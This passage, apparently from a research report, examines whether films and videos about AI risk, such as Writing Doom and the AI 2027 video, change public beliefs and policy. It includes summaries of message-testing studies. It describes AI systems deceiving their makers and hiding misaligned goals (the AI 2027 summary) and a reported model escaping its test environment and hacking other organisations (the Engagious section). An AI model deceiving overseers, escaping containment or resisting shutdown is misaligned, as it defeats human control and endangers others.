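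Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They surveyed a representative sample of 2,045 people in April and May 2022, a few months after the film came out. Among both Republicans and Democrats, viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental views.

The two results are compatible. A Republican who thinks the film sneers at people like them will probably not become absorbed in it, and so would count towards Marshall and Lu's 15% but not among Merry and Payne's absorbed viewers. Neither survey can show that the film changed anyone's views, because people chose whether to watch it.

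A partisan comedy about AI could have a similar effect. Democrats are already more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast, and a satire that only one side enjoyed might widen the gap. An AI law will probably need votes from both parties to pass Congress.

### From climate change to AGI

None of these experiments used comedy about AGI, and there may not yet be one that does. Some of the findings probably carry over. People are likely to discount jokes about AI at least as much as jokes about student debt, because a machine takeover already sounds like the plot of a film. But opinions about AI may be easier to change than opinions about the climate, which people have been arguing about for decades. In Droog and Burgers' first climate experiment, the average reader already rated climate change at 81 out of 100 as a problem, which left little room for an increase. That can't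 be the whole reason the jokes didn't work, because opinions on student debt started at around 66 and didn't move either.

Oliver's debate is the hardest of these successes to repeat. According to Brewer and McKnight's analysis, the segment changed viewers' own beliefs by convincing them that scientists agreed, and a comedian can't do that for a risk on which scientists disagree. AI experts would also be hard to sort into two sides, because at least a fifth of those in Field's survey think catastrophic risks are overstated but still deserve researchers' concern.

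## What have AI safety groups made for mass audiences, and whom did it reach?

AI safety groups have reached far more people with free online videos than *The AI Doc* reached in cinemas. Their biggest success, a 34-minute video based on *AI 2027*, has had more than 10 million views. Its makers know what it cost and how long viewers watched, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Why campaigners began to make their own stories

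After years of seeing the Terminator above news articles about its work, the Future of Life Institute decided to pay for different stories. Another reason, Emilia Javorsky told Scientific American, was that people can't reduce risks they can't imagine. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team had similar hopes for its scenario, because a story makes a risk feel more pressing and real than an abstract argument does. A group that commissions its own film can also end it with the machine winning, without having to persuade a studio.

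An early example is *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film the Future of Life Institute made with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In it, a salesman presents a palm-sized drone that can recognise a person's face and kill that person with a small explosive charge. Swarms of the drones then murder politicians and students. At the end, Russell appears as himself and warns that there isn't much time left to prevent this.

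The film's subject was much easier to film than misalignment because the weapon is visible and viewers can understand the danger in seconds. The scenario also doesn't require superintelligence, since people choose the targets.

### *Writing Doom*

From May to August 2024, the Future of Life Institute ran a contest for creative work for the general public about the risks of superintelligence, with a top prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000, according to its *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024). The contest received more than 180 entries, including videos, games, graphic novels and short stories.

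The Future of Life Institute told entrants that researchers saw a 10% chance of "a system of this kind" by 2027. That figure is the early end of the forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The institute left out the median, and the survey question wasn't about superintelligence. An entrant who relied on the figure could easily have written a story with a misleading date.

The grand prize went to Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute comedy drama released on YouTube on 24 October 2024 (Pluimers, 2025, *Writing Doom*). In the film, a group of television writers, one of them an AI researcher, plan a new season of their show with an artificial superintelligence as the villain. A viewer's blog post, *Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), recommends the film to people of any background because the researcher avoids technical language.

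A realistic superintelligence gives writers very little plot to work with. A television villain normally wants revenge, power or something the heroes have, but a misaligned AI needn't care about the heroes at all. The show then lacks the personal conflict that usually keeps an audience watching for a whole season.

The heroes also need a way to fight back, but a system much cleverer than they are would already have stopped them from switching it off. Writers could give the machine a careless flaw at the end, as many films do, but that would make it less believable as a superintelligence. An accurate version could last only one scene, in which everyone dies without being sure how it happened.

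Shepherd avoids this problem by setting the drama in the writers' room, where people can disagree, make jokes and lose arguments without anyone having to defeat a machine. The setting also gives non-experts a reason to ask obvious questions. *The AI Doc* uses an expectant father for the same purpose. The approach would be hard to repeat, because a second film about writers who can't write a film about superintelligence would be less interesting. *Writing Doom* also doesn't show what losing control would look like.

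By September 2025 the film had about 507,000 views, roughly four times the number of people who saw *The AI Doc* in American cinemas. But YouTube counts people who leave long before the end, so a view shows much less commitment than a cinema ticket. The Future of Life Institute has continued to promote short films, and in September 2026 it released *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode with Tom Cozens about a short film on the AI race.

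### How *AI 2027* became a video

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, published *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video about *AI 2027*. It was the first long video on a new channel, AI in Context. 80,000 Hours wrote in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress.

The presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor, and the producer, Phoebe Brooks, came from film. Floyd tells the story in order, from the unreliable AI agents of 2025 to a system called Agent-4 that does almost all of OpenBrain's research. He uses blocks to show how much computing power each model needed, and runs out of blocks when OpenBrain trains its next model. Interviews with the scenario's writers break up the narration.

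The most effective scene is probably a committee meeting. OpenBrain's safety team has evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Ten people must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Floyd asks viewers to pause and think about how they would vote, then reveals that the committee votes six to four to keep using it. The scene gives people a reason to care about an abstract trade-off without making any of the humans a villain.

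The video also explains misalignment more fully than most films do. Agent-2 mostly wants what its makers want but flatters people. Agent-3 has learnt to deceive them because deception earned it rewards in training. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from theirs and hides this. Floyd adds that none of this requires consciousness, just as he thinks Volkswagen wants less regulation without thinking it is alive.

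Some caveats survive from the original. In Coconote's machine-made transcript, *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, Floyd calls OpenBrain fictional and describes the first ending as the authors' best guess. One of the authors compares the future to a branching structure and says they could write out only one and a half branches.

But Floyd introduces the scenario as a "month-by-month prediction" and says that "it predicts the extinction of the human race unless we make different choices". The story reaches its first ending without any mention that the authors meant it as a fast scenario, or that their median forecasts were later. Saying "most of the authors expect this to take longer" would have taken about three seconds, but it would have made the story somewhat less urgent, which may be why such sentences are rare in popular videos.

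In its review of the project, 80,000 Hours lists viewers' complaints that the video was too speculative, alarmist and credulous about language models, and that it framed the United States and China badly. Matt Reardon objected that it didn't make an argument. His criticism is partly fair, since a vivid sequence of events can feel convincing even when several steps are guesses.

The channel's third video, based on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tried to correct this by presenting a whole argument for the risk. Some readers of 80,000 Hours' announcement found the video too technical for a general audience, or couldn't tell why its fictional AI, Sable, acted as it did.

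### Who watched the *AI 2027* video

The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. 80,000 Hours reports that the video had nearly two million in its first week. It had 8.9 million by December 2025 and more than 10 million in early 2026. A second video, about the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, passed three million, so the first video's success wasn't entirely luck.

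By December 2025 people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching the *AI 2027* video. Cinema audiences watched *The AI Doc* for around 200,000 hours in total, assuming everyone who bought a ticket stayed to the end. The average view of the *AI 2027* video lasted only about ten minutes, or 29% of its length. Someone who left at that point would have missed both endings and the committee's vote, though the average combines people who left at once with people who watched it all.

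80,000 Hours emailed the video to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers, who were more likely than most people to be interested already. However, only about 4% of the video's traffic came from outside YouTube, and people became more likely to click on it after the first wave. This suggests that YouTube's recommendations reached a new audience, though the organisation says it has no good data on who those viewers are.

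Videos from other channels show that the topic itself attracts viewers. A video from Species, Drew Spartz's YouTube channel, reached eight million views in three weeks, according to *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*. The BBC World Service's video about *AI 2027* also did unusually well for the BBC. 80,000 Hours credits its own video's success to good production and a charming presenter, but the appeal of a frightening story about the near future may explain much of it.

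### What an hour of attention costs

In September 2025 Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare such channels. Austin Chen works at Manifund, which funds AI safety videos, and Marcus Abramovitch helps to choose its grants. They wanted a figure that donors could use in the way they use cost-effectiveness estimates for health charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

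Views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures audience quality. A random person anywhere in the world scores 1, and someone with more influence or a more useful career ahead scores higher. Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message, with the average video by Robert Miles, one of the first AI safety YouTubers, set at 1. Qm runs from –1 to 1 and measures how far the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who wanted AI development to speed up could therefore give the same video a negative score.

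They estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. By comparison, a dollar buys about 8 unadjusted minutes of YouTube advertising, or 10 minutes of someone's time at the average global wage. Spartz's channel, the sponsored interview podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes did best.

Rational Animations, which makes animated stories and explainers, came eighth. It had the most views but had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. Animation is expensive, and the channel compares badly with AI in Context, which spent about $126,000 on one video with a presenter and some props. But AI in Context had only one major release at the time, and a channel with years of videos gives a better idea of how its next video will do.

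Most of the replies to *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the version of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, were about the figures behind its estimates. Michael Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok, found that the study had undercounted his viewing time roughly tenfold. With the corrected viewing time and Abramovitch's own estimate of Trazzi's costs, the clips received 160 minutes of viewing per dollar instead of 18. Miles replied that the study had overestimated his funding and left out the videos he made for another channel, Computerphile. By his calculation, the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15.

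The quality weights matter just as much. Miles's videos had a combined weight of 12 and Trazzi's clips 0.1, so a minute of Miles counted for as much as two hours of Trazzi. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people, mostly at a San Francisco workspace and a social event, to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone thought of Miles first. That is good evidence of his reputation in San Francisco, but poor evidence of whose videos would affect the general public. Trazzi argued for a weight of 1.0 for his clips, which would have made their estimated cost-effectiveness ten times as high with the same viewership.

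Another reader recalculated the ranking using views instead of minutes, arguing that a person's first minute of exposure matters far more than the hundredth. These are eight of the ten results.

| Channel | What it makes | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Trazzi on TikTok | Short clips, mostly from interviews | 217 |
| AI in Context | Long documentary videos | 36 |
| Species | Long narrated videos | 35 |
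| *Cognitive Revolution* | Interviews | 23 |
| The AI Risk Network | Podcasts, including *Last Laugh* | 8 |
| Robert Miles | Explainers | 7 |
| Rational Animations | Animation | 5 |
| *Doom Debates* | Debates and interviews | 1 |

Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone takes action because of a one-minute video. He would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. Which view is right probably depends on the video's purpose. A short clip may be enough to tell people that experts are worried about AI, but it won't make them become researchers.

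Abramovitch warned that the study shouldn't cause large changes in funding. Mox, the workspace where he had asked many of his questions, still used an estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a paid three-month programme for twenty video-makers. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* calls this "attention arbitrage", a description that depends on attention being the thing worth buying.

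### Why minutes watched don't show changed beliefs

Watch time is a poor measure of whether a video changed anyone's mind. Someone may watch all 34 minutes of the *AI 2027* video because they already agree with it, enjoy disaster stories, or have it on in the background. Both the study's formula and YouTube's statistics would give that person more weight than someone who changed their mind in the first five minutes and then stopped watching. Likes are no better, since people tend to like videos that confirm what they think.

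80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. At $0.11 per hour of viewing, the equivalent of an hour of reading could therefore cost anywhere from $0.33 to $33. 80,000 Hours considers even $33 acceptable, but with a hundredfold range, the effect of the viewing is still largely unknown.

Counting viewers' actions gets closer to an answer. In the forum discussion, Trazzi cited a video that the YouTuber Siliconversations made with the campaign group ControlAI, urging people to email their political representatives about AI. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. Rational Animations has a much larger audience, but its animated video with ControlAI produced fewer emails. Trazzi thinks this was because Siliconversations devoted his whole video to the request. However, many of the people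 who sent emails may have been worried already and only needed to be told what to do.

The Existential Risk Observatory tries to inform the public about such dangers and surveys people about their beliefs. Its founder reported in the same discussion that an average of 22% of those surveyed changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing one of its articles or videos, and that the effect lasted. He also estimated that the group's work had converted 1.8 million people. That estimate is much less useful than the 22% figure because it relies mainly on newspapers' circulation and so counts many people who never opened the article. But the people surveyed knew they were in a survey, and they probably read more carefully than someone scrolling on a phone.

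A better test would randomly assign people to watch the *AI 2027* video or something unrelated, then question them a month later about timelines, risk and policy. The video cost about $160,000, so such a study would have been a modest addition to the budget. The study might also show whether the story leaves people feeling helpless. A reader of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* described "dread" at the thought that there was nothing to be done, and suggested that later videos offer practical steps. The channel has since built a web page for viewers who want to know what to do next.

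### Is it advocacy in disguise?

The institute's contest asked for work about the dangers of superintelligence, so an entry concluding that the danger was exaggerated had little chance of winning. A later contest, Keep The Future Human, required entries to explore or illustrate the key messages of an essay against building superintelligence. Artists who accept such terms may sincerely agree with them, as Shepherd seems to, but the funder still chooses the conclusion before anyone writes the story. The Qm term in Abramovitch and Chen's formula explicitly rewards this.

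Public health has used similar methods for decades, under the name entertainment-education. In the late 1980s, the Harvard School of Public Health persuaded American television writers to mention designated drivers in their scripts. Few people would object to that, because the advice was sound and a story with a purpose can still be honest. The Future of Life Institute has worked with Hollywood, Health & Society, an organisation from this tradition that works with screenwriters, to run a contest for television scripts about fair and beneficial uses of AI. The winning script was about a murder in a town where AI serves everyone equally well. The institute has therefore funded hopeful stories as well as frightening ones, although both kinds support its campaign for a different approach to AI.

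The comparison with health is only partly convincing, because nobody seriously disputes that drunk drivers kill people, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. A story that dramatises a contested forecast needs more caveats than one that teaches a settled fact, and its viewers have more reason to want to know who paid for it.

In *Slaughterbots*, Russell makes the film's purpose plain by addressing the audience. *Writing Doom* is less direct. Its YouTube title includes the word "award-winning" but doesn't mention that the award came from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, though the institute openly introduced Shepherd on its own podcast as the winner of "our" contest. 80,000 Hours released the *AI 2027* video on its own channel, directs viewers to its advice at the end, and has published an unusually detailed account of the costs. Rational Animations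 confirmed its total funding to Abramovitch, who had already traced about $2.8 million to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and $400,000 to the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed.

Most of those details are on a forum where donors and campaigners talk to one another, and few of the videos' millions of viewers will look there. A line on screen could easily name the main funder and its position on AI. This might make some viewers more sceptical, but without it they have to trust a story told by people they know nothing about.

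## Do warnings of extinction persuade more people than warnings about harms closer to home?

Warnings of extinction make people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause it, and they don't seem to make people care less about present harms. But when researchers ask which warning would get someone to sign a petition or contact a politician, extinction ranks last or close to last. Campaigners who disagree about which warning to use can therefore each cite evidence, because some of it is about belief and some is about action.

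### The dispute among campaigners

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise communicators to begin with jobs, children and relationships. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but they think most people are badly equipped to act on that warning. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death and underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. People also struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives, and nobody has experienced a machine takeover. They draw these ideas from research on other subjects and concede that they have no direct evidence that the same tendencies affect how people react to AI.

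They still hope their approach will reduce the risk of catastrophe. Public anger about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against a system that nobody can control. They admit the anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants people to say what they believe about the danger of AI "loudly and often". In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners pick up on social cues. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and they are more likely to treat the threat as obvious and serious if the speaker does.

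The answer depends largely on whether concern about one harm spreads to others. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use may be satisfied when the company moves it to another county, though the move leaves the risk from the AI systems inside it unchanged. But someone who first gets interested in AI because of a child's chatbot may go on to ask what else its makers can't control. None of the studies below followed people for long enough to see which happens more often.

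### Belief, worry, priority, policy and action

A message can change how likely people think a catastrophe is, how much they worry about it, how high a priority they give it, which policies they support, or what they are willing to do. These can easily change in different directions, as they did for the German cinemagoers who left *The Day After Tomorrow* more willing to act on climate change but less convinced that it was likely.

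Several other studies bear on the dispute. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested news headlines. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested written arguments, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a talk. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial, which it summarises in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) tested scripts on focus groups.

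| Study | People | Outcome measured | Result for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Which message would most make them act | Lowest of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Willingness to act | Last of 11 arguments |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and UK | Whether AI could cause various harms, how likely they are and how much they would matter | Slightly stronger belief that AI could cause catastrophe |
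| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | Believed probability | Very small rise, or a fall when counter-arguments came too |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | Believed probability, confidence and priority | Average estimate up by six percentage points |
| Engagious | Focus groups of American conservatives and liberals | Reactions to a script, and support for policies | Plausible to both groups only after a real incident |

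### Asking people what would make them act

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, respondents each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and chose which would be most likely, and which least likely, to make them take action such as signing a petition.

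Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's abstract describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

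This method ranks messages well but can't show how persuasive any of them is. Someone who found all four messages alarming would still have to pick one as the weakest, so extinction could finish last without putting anybody off. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of what a campaigner might say about it. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Different extinction messages might have done better too.

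People are also poor judges of what would persuade them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, by one of the researchers on a 2026 climate study, reports that people said they wanted gentle, polite messages. When her team tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better. That is a reason to distrust any ranking based on people's predictions about themselves. But messages about floods near people's homes also did well in the test, which supports the advice to start with harms close to home.

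Social Change Lab's trial avoids some of these problems because it randomly assigned people to read about different harms and then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, gives some of the scores on an index that sets the strongest argument at 100. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure is for the whole trial.

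The two tests agree about extinction but differ on what campaigners should say instead. The American results would lead a campaigner to talk about jobs, and the British results to talk about data centres' use of water and energy. The American test didn't include the environment, and the British trial had no argument about children and AI companions. Jobs may be a weaker theme than the American ranking suggests. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, with little connection to politics.

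The forum post also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people to London in February 2026, with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. It treats the difference as Social Change Lab's result "written in behaviour". But signing a petition takes far less effort than marching, and the people in Pennsylvania were opposing a specific project that local officials could refuse, which no council can do with superintelligence.

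Warnings of extinction may work better on other audiences. The same post credits three people at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about extinction. A legislator who hears the case in a private meeting has time to ask questions and already has a way to act on the answers.

The harm that alarms people most differs from the one that would make them act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. A film-maker who wants to frighten people and a campaigner who wants signatures could both follow Social Change Lab's research and choose different subjects.

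Both organisations have a stake in the results. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk and had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a survey four months earlier. In its funding request, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promises evidence that AI safety campaigners can use immediately, and lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent supporters. That funder might like to see an environmental message win, but Social Change Lab registered its plans before collecting the data, which leaves less room to steer the result. It also acknowledges that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it. Trippenbach and colleagues had no obvious reason to want the extinction warning to do badly, since they say it was the warning that moved them.

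### Changing people's estimates

In 2024 AI Impacts asked members of the American public how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Each person then read one of eleven arguments, which included the misalignment argument, and answered again.

In the first round, each argument came with counter-arguments. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists among them the objection that the misalignment argument also seems to apply to corporations, which haven't wiped anyone out. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered theirs still said the argument was fairly compelling.

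The main round, with 500 people, left out the counter-arguments. This time 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. With a sample that size, the difference between 20% and 15% could easily be luck. AI Impacts also compared separate rounds, one of them very small, instead of randomly assigning people to see counter-arguments or not.

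One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, presented as a reason to fear AI although its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. People who call an argument compelling may just be saying politely that it was clear, which is a problem for any message test that relies on such ratings.

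The argument that experts are worried did worst. One reader of the results suggested that it reassured many participants because it included expert estimates of the chance of extinction such as 5%, while the average participant had started at 24%. This result is awkward for communicators who rely mainly on expert opinion, and for documentaries that consist mostly of experts talking.

AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy", and the response format also affected people's answers. People gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they used a slider or typed a number, perhaps because a button marked "less than 1%" made a low answer seem more acceptable.

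### An hour with Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Soares at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. Kestin raised objections, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier systems because they learn from human writing. Eighty-nine audience members answered the same questions before and after the event.

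People estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies faced little outside interference. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
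|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | –4 |

The talk affected newcomers most, which supports Soares's view that people can handle a direct warning. The fall among experts comes from just two people. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who had changed their minds may have decided they hadn't known much beforehand.

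The audience was unusual because they had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave on a similar question in 2023, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%. The two men on stage also wrote the paper, and the audience answered the second survey while the book's author was still in the building.

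Still, the audience heard objections and became more worried on average, while most of the AI Impacts readers who changed their minds after seeing objections became less worried. This may be because Soares could answer Kestin, whereas AI Impacts listed counter-arguments without replies, though the audiences also differed in many other ways.

*Effective AI Outreach* describes a campaigner's pilot study with much more striking results. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79% of people said they had become more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But these people were reporting their own change of mind, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess the hoped-for answer when asked whether it worried them. Asking about concern before and after would have been a better test.

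### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the subject would differ.

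The headlines about catastrophe slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, where an equivalent change would be about twice as large, the increase was only 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Concern about present harms mostly held steady. The main sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who saw the catastrophe headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result fell just short of statistical significance after the same correction, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

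*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post from the side that fears extinction, accepts the finding but objects to Hoes calling that fear "sci-fi doom". The phrase suggests that Hoes, at least, wasn't looking for a result that would please that side.

The experiments address only part of the critics' complaint. A person can worry about biased hiring software and extinction at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. Extinction could crowd out other subjects in the press and in parliament even if no reader becomes less concerned about them. Hoes and Gilardi also gave people a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to what campaigners care about, but their article focuses on ratings of AI's capabilities and of how likely and serious the harms are.

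Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. But they thought the two would matter about equally if they happened, although human extinction would presumably be much worse than a harm like job loss. Some participants probably pictured something much milder than extinction, or used the top of the scale for anything very bad.

### Present harms first, extinction last

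In July and August 2026, Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The best-received script began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It moved on to emerging problems, then to catastrophic misuse and AI as a threat in its own right, and ended with proposals for regulation.

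In the first round, the script supported its catastrophic claims with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real case in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it and many were horrified, and Engagious reports that catastrophic risks stopped sounding like scaremongering.

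Both camps can claim this result, because the script starts close to home, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, but also tells people outright that AI could threaten humanity. Engagious doesn't report testing a version that opened with extinction, so the order may not have mattered. Engagious also changed several things between the rounds. For example, the second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a client, and it calls the case against regulation "the opposition script".

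The Hugging Face incident may matter more than the order of the warnings. Harms involving jobs, children and data centres are close to home, but people have also already seen them. The Hugging Face case was remote from most participants' lives, yet it made loss of control plausible to them. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google searches. Searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, whereas the much-publicised 2023 statement on extinction risk had hardly affected searches about regulation. Their message test also took place nine months before Engagious' first focus groups, so a message about losing control of AI might rank higher now that there are real cases to describe.

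The focus groups also supported regulation whether or not they feared catastrophe. Engagious tested six measures, including government safety tests, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch". Conservatives liked these specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them. Campaigners who want only measures like these may not need to mention extinction. But Soares and others who want to stop companies from building superintelligence have a harder case to make, because job losses and noisy data centres don't by themselves justify banning a technology that doesn't exist yet.

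### From messages to films

The rankings are a poor guide to which films would work, because the ranked messages were only about a sentence long. A sentence about extinction is abstract, but a film can show the danger to a particular family in a particular place. In *The AI Doc*, Roher asks whether to have a child, which combines extinction and children, two themes that Trippenbach and colleagues ranked against each other. Reluctance to think about death doesn't seem to keep people away from the cinema either, since many bought tickets to see the northern hemisphere freeze in *The Day After Tomorrow*. But they may be comfortable watching because they don't believe it, in which case the film overcomes one barrier to action, avoidance, but not another, disbelief.

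Real incidents are probably valuable in film and television too. When Engagious' participants heard about the escaped model, they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Mission: Impossible*, though the script had encouraged them by mentioning Hollywood. They already knew the images from these films, and the incident gave them a reason to take those images seriously. A documentary can supply both the images and the real incident. A drama can also use a real case, but viewers may not know which parts happened unless the film makes this clear.

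The effect of leaving out objections may also carry over to film. Most films about dangerous AI don't list counter-arguments, and an absorbed viewer is less likely to think of any. That could make a film more persuasive than a balanced article right after watching, but viewers would be unprepared if a friend later asked why nobody turned the machine off. AI Impacts, Hoes and Gilardi, and Kestin and Soares all questioned people in the same sitting, before they had a chance to hear such objections from others.

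## Have films changed government policy on AI?

The best-documented case of a film influencing policy is *WarGames* (1983), which led the US president to ask a question that contributed to a directive on computer security, though experts had been warning about the problem for years. The best-known case involving AI policy is weaker: an aide said a *Mission: Impossible* film gave President Biden more to worry about, but Biden's staff were already working on AI. There is much less evidence that films can change policy by changing public opinion than by prompting a president to ask questions.

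### *WarGames* and the president's question

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into the main computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The computer runs war simulations and also controls the missiles, and the game he starts nearly causes a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, co-writer Lawrence Lasker, who had known the Reagans since childhood, recalls arranging the screening through Nancy Reagan.

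Four days later, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on protecting telecommunications and computers. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reconstructed these events from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library.

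There is good evidence that the screening took place and that the question was asked. It is harder to show that the question led to the directive, because much else was happening at the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1967 | Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warns that outsiders could break into networked computers |
| 1977 | A presidential directive sets policy on protecting telecommunications |
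| February 1983 | The research service of Congress publishes a 241-page report on computer security |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan questions Vessey |
| 29 August 1983 | A working group meets for the first time to rewrite the 1977 directive |
| September and October 1983 | A House subcommittee holds hearings on computer security |
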